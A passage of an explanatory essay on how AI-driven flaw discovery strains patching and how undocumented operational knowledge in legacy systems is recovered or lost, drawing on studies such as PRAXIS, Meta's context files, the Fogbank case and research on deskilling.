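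Firmer evidence shows that organisations now have far more patches to install. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. November's fixed nearly 1,100. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to "a deluge of patches", though his company sells protection against the attacks that patches are meant to prevent.

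### Finding a flaw and learning what depends on it

An AI model can often find a security flaw by reading the code that contains it. But that code may not show what will break when someone fixes the flaw, because the information may be in another program, another company's equipment or the memory of whoever set up the connection. Binns, the engineer at the chip factory, had the same problem when he fixed bugs.

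In the wholesaler example, suppose an AI model scans the company's computers and finds that the program that receives the supplier's price file still accepts an obsolete form of encryption, which an attacker could break. The finding is correct, and the fix is to switch off the old encryption. However, the supplier's machine is fifteen years old and cannot use anything newer. The night after the change, the wholesaler's computer refuses the supplier's connection, and the invoice job stalls because the price file hasn't arrived. In the morning, somebody sees that the job is stuck, looks up the nearest entry in the runbook and restarts the job, which then bills every customer at the old prices.

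The scan took seconds. Someone could have found out about the supplier's machine with a phone call, but only if they knew to make it. Marta would have thought of it at once if she had been in the room. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, describes the same weakness in patch approval. He told Forlini that an AI tool may not know what else a fix will break, and that the person approving it "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

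The difficulty grows with the number of flaws. A company that used every product in Microsoft's monthly update, and spent half a working day per fix checking what depends on the code before patching it, would need 85 days of work in a month with 170 fixes. That is full-time work for about four people. With 1,400 fixes it would need 700 days, or about 33 people. Real companies use only some of the products and can check many fixes together, so they need less time, but their workload would still grow eightfold.

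Hiring more people only partly solves this. A thousand new contractors can install many patches, but they start without knowing which of a bank's older programs depend on the code they are changing. Few people do know, and each of them now has several times as many questions to answer. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, similarly told ABC News that detection had become dramatically better but correction had not improved as much.

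AI can also speed up some of the checking. A model that reads all of a company's code can trace which programs call the one being changed, and it can run tests on a copy of the system. These methods work for dependencies that appear in the code, but they would not have revealed the supplier's machine, and a test copy of the FAA's network would have revealed the problem only if it had included a faulty fibre line in the right place.

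### The risk of patching late

Goldstein thinks companies no longer have time for the natural response, which is to slow down and check each patch properly. When he was in charge of technology for the city of Chicago, and later for a hedge fund, his teams let patches "bake in", waiting while other organisations installed them first and found out whether they broke anything. In November, the NSA told organisations to immediately patch newly found flaws in PHP, the software behind most of the world's websites, or take their systems offline. Attackers were using the flaws within days.

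Waiting to install a published patch can even increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. AI makes that comparison faster too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, accepts that staff sometimes lack time to test every update and that some updates will break things. He compares patching despite this to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

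Whether a company should wait to patch depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. In another invented example, a patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that would cost $1 million, and a week of checking would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by $10,000. If there is a 0.1% chance that attackers will use the flaw that week, and a break-in would cost $5 million, waiting adds an expected loss of $5,000, so checking is worthwhile. If attackers are already using the flaw and the chance is 5%, waiting adds an expected loss of $250,000, and the company should patch immediately and prepare for something to break.

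The calculation needs an estimate of how likely the patch is to cause an outage, and a company does not know this for a legacy system whose dependencies nobody has recorded. Thousands of other users have usually tested a patch to a widely used program on an ordinary laptop, but a bank's own forty-year-old payment program has no other users who could find a problem first. If staff have time to check only a few patches carefully, they should choose the ones for systems like the bank's.

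Companies can also limit the damage without waiting for complete knowledge. They can install a patch on a small part of the system first and watch what happens, provided they keep track of which machines have it. They can keep the old version ready, although Knight Capital's rollback showed that restoring it may make things worse. They can also disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet while they investigate, the second of the two choices the NSA offered. Disconnecting it causes an outage too, but the company controls the timing and extent.

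The argument for speed does not apply to El Dorado, because nobody has suggested that attackers were about to exploit the site's copper line. L3Harris calls such lines "increasingly unsupportable", which is a reason to replace them over months or years, but the work did not have to happen that Friday. The site had already run on its old equipment for 23 days after the first installation failed, and waiting another week would have done almost no harm. If an organisation treats every change as urgent because some security patches are urgent, it will take risks like this one for no benefit.

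Steinhauer hopes the rush will pass, because he expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair their older software. Microsoft's total did drop between October and November, but two months are too few to show a trend, and stronger models may find flaws that today's models miss. Companies also keep writing new code, much of it with AI. In the meantime, Goldstein advises having a person who understands the system approve whatever goes into it. A bank may have no such person if everyone who wrote its payment program has retired.

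## Recovering undocumented rules from code and from experts

A program still runs on its programmers' rules after they retire, and an AI agent may be able to work out some of those rules. Researchers have recovered many such rules from code and from records of experts' decisions, mostly ones that nobody had stated but that had left signs in the material.

### Code that ran and failed every test

*PRAXIS*, the study that described an agent confidently submitting a useless program, comes from Peking University, the National University of Singapore and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its main benchmark was *KOCO-BENCH* (2026), which covers 11 specialised software frameworks and 25 real projects built on them. In each task, an agent must write a missing function that passes every test.

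The agent OpenHands, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19.1% of the tasks. To test whether it was failing because it couldn't find the relevant code in a large project, the researchers gave it all the code that a correct solution depends on. Its success rate rose by 19.9% in relative terms, to about 23%. They then had the agent explore the project and summarise what it learned about that code. Adding these summaries raised the success rate by a further 4.8% in relative terms, or about one percentage point. Even with all the necessary code and the summaries, the agent failed roughly three quarters of the tasks.

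In one failed task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search component. The component converts passages of text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts a user's question in the same way, finds the closest passages, and passes them to a language model that writes the answer. The agent's function followed the patterns in the surrounding code and ran without error, but it failed every test because it broke two undocumented rules, which *PRAXIS* calls contracts.

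One rule concerned a template, a standard wording that the project wraps around text before converting it to numbers. Another part of the program already put each question into this template, so the passages needed it too. Otherwise, the numbers for questions and passages would not match up properly. The agent converted the passages without the template. Users would still have received answers, but from less relevant passages.

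The other rule was that the connection to the language model had to be registered in a shared directory, where two parts of the program looked for it. The agent's function created the connection and correctly passed it to the search component, but didn't register it. The two parts that checked the directory found nothing and switched to a default model without any error message.

Such rules are undocumented knowledge. *PRAXIS* calls them tacit, but they are not tacit in Polanyi's sense, since each fits easily into a sentence. Nobody had written down that the new function had to match, but the code showed the template in the part that handles questions and the directory lookups in the other two parts. These signs give a method that studies only the code some chance of recovering the rules.

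The researchers read the record of the agent's work and found no attempt to learn about either rule and no sign of doubt in its written reasoning. From this case and other failures, they concluded that such knowledge stays hidden until somebody tries to write code, that it is spread across connected parts of the program, and that an agent that lacks it does not realise anything is missing.

The last property causes the most trouble for human oversight, because an agent that doesn't notice the gap has no reason to use a search tool or ask a colleague. *PRAXIS* shows that agents sometimes overlook the gap but doesn't report how often. Benchmarks that test whether agents ask for help are better suited to measuring that.

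### Practising on functions that already work

*PRAXIS* elicits the agent's mistakes on functions for which the project already has working code. The software picks functions that contain business rules, that many other functions call, or that call many others. A language model writes a description of each function and a set of test inputs. The software then deletes the function's body, and the agent rewrites it from the description.

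Next, the software runs the original and the agent's version on the same inputs and tells the agent about any differences in the results. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version. If it still cannot match the original, the software shows it the original code. In the document-search project, an agent might practise on the function that prepares questions. It would probably leave out the template, see that its output differed, and learn that this project wraps text before converting it.

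The agent records each lesson with the situation in which it applies, the rule, the evidence, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software attaches the lesson to the function in a dependency graph, which links functions when one calls another or uses its data. It also copies the lesson to linked functions up to four steps away if a language model judges it relevant there. For example, a lesson about questions could reach the function that handles passages.

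Later agents see the lessons without having to ask, which is sensible because an agent does not know what knowledge it lacks. Some lessons appear at the start of a task, and others appear whenever the agent searches for, opens or edits a function with a lesson attached.

When several practice sessions produce the same lesson, the software merges the copies and raises the confidence score:

merged confidence = 1 − (1 − first confidence) × (1 − second confidence)

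Two lessons, each with a confidence of 0.6, merge into one with a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is above the 0.7 that a lesson needs before agents see it. The formula treats the two lessons as independent evidence, but they come from the same model studying the same code, so if the model makes the same mistake twice, merging gives the mistaken lesson a higher confidence.

The researchers kept the functions used for practice separate from those in the test. Success rates rose in all four combinations of agent and model that they tried:

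| Agent and model | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The method helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but Qwen3.6-Plus very little. The published percentages fit a total of 131 tasks, in which case Qwen solved only two more. DeepSeek solved 42 tasks with the method, six more than with the best rival agent. *PRAXIS* suggests that generally strong models with little training in these fields benefit most, but three models are too few to confirm this. Stronger models released since then may infer more from reading the code and so gain less from the method.

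The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. DeepSeek's success rate fell most, from 32.1% to 27.5%, when the agent drew its lessons from reading the code without practising. Reading, combined with the rest of the method, still produced more than half of the improvement over 19.1%, so the researchers go too far in taking the drop as confirmation that reading code cannot recover such rules.

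Two engineers rated a sample of 75 lessons at an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness. That is encouraging, though an outside engineer might miss a mistaken rule that a maintainer would catch.

Naur claimed that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, and that a newcomer had to work closely with programmers who already had the theory. In a passage quoted by the programmer Jimmy Miller, the computer scientist Donald Knuth called this claim an "unproved assertion" and said he trusted better methods of documentation. *PRAXIS* gives Knuth some support, since its agent had no access to the original programmers but recovered enough rules to solve many more tasks. But Naur's idea of a theory includes being able to justify what the program does, which is much more than passing a test requires.

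In *PRAXIS*, the agent checks its answers against the old code instead of asking an experienced colleague. The comparison can show that an answer is different, but not why. It also assumes that the old code is right. If the original function has a bug and the agent writes a correct version, the software reports a difference, and later agents may learn from it to reproduce the bug. An agent that practised on Knight Capital's router after 2005 could have learned that Power Peg keeps sending orders without checking how many shares it has traded, which was accurate but would have been disastrous to follow as a rule.

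Sometimes a bug needs to stay, as Binns found at the chip factory when other people's programs had adjusted to one. An agent cannot tell whether a bug needs to stay just by comparing two versions of a function.

### Meta's context files

In April 2026, Meta described using AI agents to document one of its large data-processing systems, which has more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. When engineers asked agents to change it, the agents guessed at its conventions and often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

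Meta divided the documentation work among more than 50 specialised agents. Some read every file and answered five questions about each module: what it configures, how people usually change it, what causes failures, what it depends on, and what otherwise undocumented knowledge the code comments contain. Others turned the answers into 59 context files, reviewed them in three rounds and corrected them.

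The files record more than 50 patterns that are not obvious from the code. For example, two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and swapping them produces wrong output with no error. Dozens of values are labelled "deprecated", which normally means that programmers should stop using them and may eventually delete them, but these must stay to keep the system compatible with existing data. An agent tidying the code would have good reason to delete them. At Knight, by contrast, deleting an old function would have been the right thing to do, so an agent cannot tell from a "deprecated" label alone whether code is safe to delete.

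Meta's claim that this knowledge had existed only in engineers' heads, entirely unwritten, cannot be quite right, because the agents found it by reading files, and one of their questions was about comments. The engineers probably knew each rule explicitly, while the code contained scattered signs of it, as in the *PRAXIS* example. Anything the engineers knew that left no sign in the files is still missing from the 59 context files, and Meta has no easy way to tell how much that is.

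The published evidence for a benefit is thin. In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the context files used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens. Meta also says that working out how to make a complex change now takes about 30 minutes instead of about two days of research and talking to engineers. The company does not report whether the agents' changes were correct more often, although subtly wrong code was the original complaint.

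The files' quality scores rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5 over the three rounds, but AI reviewers gave those scores. Meta also verified every file path in the documents, which is useful, but a document can point to all the right files and still state a false rule about them. The same limit applies to the automated jobs that refresh the documents every few weeks, which validate paths, look for gaps and run the AI reviewers again. These jobs should reliably detect a moved file, but it is much harder to detect a rule that is no longer true, which may be what misled the AI tool in Amazon's wiki incident.

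Each context file is 25 to 35 lines long, or about 1,000 tokens, and agents load one only when it is relevant. Meta says that all 59 together take up less than 0.1% of a modern model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. By its own figures, they would fill about 6% of a one-million-token window, so the 0.1% probably describes a single file. In either case, the space they take up is not a serious objection to using them.

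### Whether AI-written context files help

Meta presented its project partly as an answer to academic research that had found AI-written context files harmful. It did not name the research, but the description fits *Evaluating AGENTS.md* by Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026). They tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from 11 popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own context files.

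With AI-written files, the average success rate fell by 0.5 percentage points on the popular projects and by 2 points on the others. Neither drop was statistically significant, and chance could easily explain both, so these results don't establish that the files harm success. It is clearer that they raised costs, by 20% and 23%, without any measurable benefit. Developer-written files raised success by 2.4 points, which was also not significant, but they did significantly better than the AI-written ones.

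Agents did follow the instructions in the context files. When a context file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and when no file mentioned it they almost never did. The problem seems to have been what the context files contained. Nearly all those written by three of the four models included an overview of the project, which an agent can make for itself by looking around, and agents with an overview were no faster at reaching the files they needed to change.

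Meta replied that the research used projects such as Django and matplotlib, which models already know from training, so a context file adds nothing new. Meta's own code is private, and no model has trained on it. This is a reasonable point, but it does not explain the results from the 12 lesser-known projects, where AI-written files did no better.

Another result from the same study is more favourable to Meta. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the lesser-known projects, AI-written files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. How much else is written down may therefore matter more than how famous the project is, and Meta may well be right to expect a benefit in a private system with few written rules. Meta could settle the question by comparing how many of its agents' changes are correct with and without the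 files.

The two sides differ less over what a context file should contain. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only specific instructions that the agent cannot find elsewhere in the project. Meta's files contain commands, the three to five most important files in a module, non-obvious patterns, and links to related files.

A smaller experiment raises a different doubt, about whether agents fail because they lack knowledge. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 17 tasks from three open-source projects. The agents worked with no context, with the developers' context file always in view, or with reference pages they could consult when they chose. Success rates stayed between 53% and 59%. Khatri examined the attempts that nearly passed and attributed their failure to a lack of programming skill, because no fact that a context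 file could supply would have fixed them.

In one of these attempts, the correct solution renewed a login token before it expired, while the agent's version waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Khatri classes this as a poor design choice, but missing knowledge could also explain it. An agent that knew why the maintainers wanted early renewal might have chosen it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. By Khatri's calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point improvement.

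One context file did seem to change how an agent worked. It warned that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes to run. With the warning always in its context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task, compared with 3.7 times without it, and finished sooner. This evidence comes from only a few tasks, but it is a plausible example of what these files are good for. The file recorded a fact that people learn by running the tests and that an agent would have trouble guessing from the code.

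### Learning from experts' decisions

People who run systems make some decisions by rules that are not in the code, and logs, messages and recordings preserve some of those decisions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could work out experts' rules from what the experts did. They studied maths tutoring for children, which is very different from running infrastructure.

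The researchers used real conversations between tutors and pupils in the first five years of school. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with the novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers gave 320 of these to GPT-4o and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process as a series of steps.

The comparison was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from structured interviews with four expert tutors. Two more versions helped separate the possible causes of any difference. GPT-4o wrote one without seeing any conversations. It wrote the other from the conversations but was limited to three steps.

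In the more interesting of two experiments, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each received one of the guides or none, and replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Cho and colleagues then calculated how far the novices' scores fell below those of experts on the same mistakes:

| Guide the novices received | Average gap below experts |
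|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's three steps, from conversations | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, any number | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about the same as experts and significantly better than novices with any other guide. This advantage appeared only when GPT-4o had both the conversations and the freedom to write more than three steps. The guide that condensed the conversations into three steps did no better than the interviews, and the freedom to write more steps was not enough without the conversations. Every novice in a group used the same document, so some of the difference may also come from that document being unusually clear.

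The successful guide improved on the interview guide mainly in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. It instructed tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Good try". The experts had been able to put this into words, since the interview guide also mentioned encouragement, but only as one of ten options within a step. GPT-4o identified how consistently the experts did it and turned it into an instruction that a beginner could follow at once.

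In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote replies using different guides. Replies written with general teaching tips from two university and college websites had overall scores that were not significantly different from those written with GPT-4o's own guide. On usefulness, however, replies written with its own guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher than those written with the general tips.

These scores should be read with some caution. The researchers did not test whether pupils learned more, and GPT-4o both wrote the guides and scored the replies, although other models gave similar results when the researchers repeated parts of the work with them. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of the replies, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall but only moderately on usefulness. In the experiment where GPT-4o wrote the replies, its best replies scored higher than those of the experts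 whose thinking it was meant to extract. This may mean the scoring rewards warm, well-phrased text more than good teaching.

The study does show that a model can find a regularity in experts' decisions that the experts themselves did not emphasise when asked. A company would find this harder to do with its own operators, because the tutoring conversations were unusually good material. They contained almost everything the tutor knew about the pupil's mistake, along with a weaker reply to each mistake that made the expert's choices stand out. The wholesaler's log does not record that Marta looked in the folder, and it contains no failed restart by a beginner for comparison.

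The number of examples also matters. When GPT-4o saw only one to three conversations, the quality of its replies was lower and unstable, and quality settled at a high level only with many more. Pupils make mistakes every day, but a plant may have had a particular emergency only twice in thirty years, so the decisions a company most wants to preserve often have the fewest recorded examples.

The model's capability also mattered. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, the extracted guides were no better than having no guide. Current models are much stronger than Haiku or GPT-4o, so they may get more from the same records, but they still cannot use an observation that nobody recorded.

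### Reasons that leave no trace

Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, measured how much of the reasoning behind a change survives in its records. They took 63 changes to five widely used open-source programs and searched the related bug reports, proposals, reviews, code comments and change descriptions for different kinds of reason:

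| What the records might explain | Changes for which they did |
|---|---|
| What the change was meant to achieve | 61 of 63 |
| Why it was needed | 34 |
| Which alternatives people considered | 9 |
| What side effects they tried to avoid | 2 |
| What constraints limited the solution | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying for AI oversight of infrastructure, because an agent often needs to know about a constraint before it changes something. Some of the changes may have had no constraints worth mentioning, and developers may have discussed others in chats and mailing lists, which the researchers did not search. The sample also left out very large changes. Even so, contributors to these public projects often work apart and have good reason to explain themselves in writing, so a company whose engineers sit in the same room may record less.

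Better reading tools can do little about missing explanations. Sun and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to find the sentences that explain a change. It found 93.2% of them, though only about half of the sentences it picked out were relevant. For 29 changes, nobody had recorded why the change was needed, so the tool could not find the reason.

When asked why a piece of code exists, a model will usually guess a plausible reason, which may be wrong. If someone saves the guess in a context file, later agents will have trouble telling it apart from something an engineer knew.

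The invoice job shows how much can depend on a reason like this. An agent that studied the wholesaler's code could discover that the scheduled run waits for the supplier's file but a restart does not. This looks like an oversight, and a careful agent might propose adding the wait to the restart, which would prevent the billing error Marta knows about.

Suppose, however, that somebody left the wait out on purpose. Six years ago the supplier's machine broke down for two days, and the wholesaler's accountant asked for a way to send invoices at the old prices in an emergency. Over lunch, a programmer agreed to make the restart skip the wait, and nobody has needed this option since. The code would look the same if the programmer had forgotten the wait, and no log of normal operation includes the emergency. If the agent adds the wait, everything will work better until the supplier's machine breaks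 down again, and then the wholesaler won't be able to send any invoices.

*Lore* (2026) calls the unrecorded reasoning behind a change its "Decision Shadow", and proposes that developers and AI agents store constraints and rejected alternatives in the description they save with each change. One sentence in such a description would have preserved the accountant's request. The method can help only with new changes, and legacy systems contain decades of changes that nobody described this way. It also relies on whoever makes a change realising that a stranger will one day need the explanation.

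Rules that can't be recovered from code have to come from people. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software work. One said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth, so "I have to ask the developer why it was written this way", which the model cannot do. Some teams had their agents pause when they lacked such knowledge, so that a developer could find the person who had it and turn the answer into instructions. In a follow-up survey of 80 builders, 83.5% of those who rated this practice considered it effective, though this is their opinion, not a measured result.

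At the wholesaler, the accountant could explain the missing wait in a minute, if she still works there.

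## How the knowledge is lost when people leave or stop doing the work

In 2000, the United States began refurbishing the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead, and needed a new supply of a secret material code-named Fogbank. The plant that made it had shut down about a decade earlier, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. For a while nobody could produce a usable batch. The case shows how an organisation can lose the ability to do something it once did routinely.

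The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, knew about the risk from the start. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the makers had kept few records in the 1980s and that only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities. The NNSA had to build a new plant and relearn the process there.

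The new team reconstructed the process from historical records, according to a 2009 article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's journal, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes. Their Fogbank did not work as intended because it was purer than the original. The old purification method had left an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had recorded or controlled the impurity because nobody knew it mattered. After tracing the problem, the team worked out how much of the impurity the process needed and added it deliberately.

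Even the original makers could not have explained this hidden dependency on the impurity, so strictly speaking, knowledge of it was never lost. Their equipment and routine had simply supplied the right amount for years. If the makers had stayed, they might have insisted on keeping the old purification step, but they could not have explained why. An AI agent working from the same records would probably have made the same mistake, and it would have had good reason to count the extra purity as an improvement.

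The NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop an alternative material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby. Some retellings give $92 million, which counts the alternative material twice.

In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied losing the recipe. It described the trouble as normal for a complex new plant but accepted that retirements had made the work harder. This is consistent with the Los Alamos account, since the NNSA may well have kept the recipe, but the recipe never listed the impurity.

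Management also deserves much of the blame. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process. The NNSA stopped funding work at the pilot plant after 2003 and resumed it only when it expected delays. In 2000, it had also dropped the idea of using an alternative material, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In a review of an earlier warhead, the NNSA itself had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the missing workforce. Better planning would have exposed the problem sooner, but someone would still have had to rediscover what the old process did.

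Organisations lose operational knowledge when experts leave, when the remaining staff stop practising, and when no newcomers learn the work. Closing the Fogbank plant caused all three. A company that gives work to AI agents can keep its experts and still lose what they know, because they no longer do the work and nobody is learning it from them.

### When the experts leave

Software researchers measure dependence on a few people with the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers who would have to leave, or be hit by a truck, before a project was in serious trouble. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used each file's history to estimate who knew it well, then removed developers from the calculation one at a time, starting with those who knew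 the most files, until more than half of the files had nobody left who knew them well. In 65% of the projects, removing one or two people was enough.

The researchers checked these estimates with developers from 67 of the projects. Developers at least partly agreed with the list of main authors in 84% of the valid answers, but with the truck factor in only 53%. Some developers evidently thought their project could survive losing its main authors, and some projects do. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their key developers. New developers took over 128 of them and kept them going.

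That 41% survival rate is little reassurance to a company, because anyone can read an open-source project's code and volunteer to maintain it, while only a bank's own staff and contractors can maintain its payment program. The truck factor is also based on who wrote the code, so it would miss someone like Marta, who may never have changed the invoice job's code but is the only person who knows when to restart it.

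Experts normally share some of what they know with colleagues before they leave. *tl;dr* (2024), a position paper on AI and software engineering, gives the example of NASA, where engineers pass important knowledge informally from one to the next. *Academia x Industry* (2026), which is about chip design, describes colleagues picking up fragments through code review, mentoring and long debugging sessions. It argues that when AI does the work, any knowledge that nobody has put into a form AI can use is lost completely, and no better model will ever recover it. That claim is too strong, since *PRAXIS* showed agents recovering some unwritten rules from code. But the paper is right that engineers learn through working together. Two engineers who spend an afternoon finding a fault also talk about much else, and that conversation doesn't happen when an agent finds the fault in four minutes.

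### When the remaining staff stop practising

Deskilling is the decline of a person's ability at a task after a machine takes it over, and the best-known recent evidence of it comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

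Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The drop remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

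This evidence applies only partly to infrastructure. Looking for growths on a screen is a visual task, and a decline within three months may reflect a new habit of waiting for the AI's prompt, which a few weeks without AI might reverse. Operators also know facts, such as which pump sticks in cold weather, and people may forget facts at a different rate than they lose visual skills. But the Polish doctors kept more of their work than many operators will. They still held the instrument and did the whole examination while the AI pointed things out, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi stopped setting the valves altogether.

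So experience may not protect people from deskilling, but we can't predict from the study how fast a grid operator or a database administrator would lose their skills. Companies that use AI agents could measure this, yet there is surprisingly little published evidence.

### When newcomers do not learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI help affects programmers learning something new. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could also use a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write the full correct code on request. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

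The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%. Participants with AI finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find out why code was failing. People need that ability when an AI agent's repair fails. The group without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

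Anthropic, which published the research, also reported how 24 of the participants with AI had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| They asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| It found and fixed their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| It wrote code, then they asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
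| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the other twelve about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Because of this and the tiny groups, the scores are only weak evidence that AI does no harm if people use it to understand what they are doing.

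The experiment has other limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, and true beginners might respond differently. Current coding agents also do far more on their own than a chat assistant in a sidebar, which leaves a newcomer with less to work out. Finally, Trio is a public library with good documentation, whereas a newcomer to the wholesaler's systems would have to learn rules that no assistant could explain.

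*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with AI help available on request, then without it again. The easier it was to request help, the more often they asked for it, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help, so asking for help may not explain all of the difference.

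None of this proves that AI is already eroding skills across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this point and explains why the question is hard to settle. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use at work cover many more people, but they measure output, which can improve even when people's own skills do not.

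AI can also interfere with teaching. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 mentors and organisers of Google Summer of Code, and on the mentors' mailing list. The programme pairs newcomers with mentors in open-source projects. Some of the newcomers later become mentors, so the programme depends on passing knowledge on. Mentors said they could no longer judge what applicants knew from the work they submitted. One accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then found that the person could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, or run basic commands. When another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, the contributors replied with an answer written by AI.

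Mentors responded by checking more, which left less time for teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up. Mentors also reported benefits, including help with onboarding and first code reviews, and one thought AI let newcomers ask more nuanced questions. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, and a mailing list tends to attract people with complaints. Still, they describe a loss that a quiz would not detect. Mentors used to learn how newcomers thought by reading their code, which told them what to explain next.

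Newcomers also need jobs where they can learn. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) analysed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. Technology companies had other reasons to hire fewer beginners, including higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic. The researchers controlled for changes that affected a whole company, which weakens these explanations but doesn't rule them out. The figures are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so they are weak evidence about hiring today.

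A company that stops hiring juniors doesn't notice any loss of knowledge at first, because its experts are still there. It notices when they retire, perhaps fifteen years later, and by then it has no partly trained staff to promote.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, foresaw much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they cannot work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. People must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

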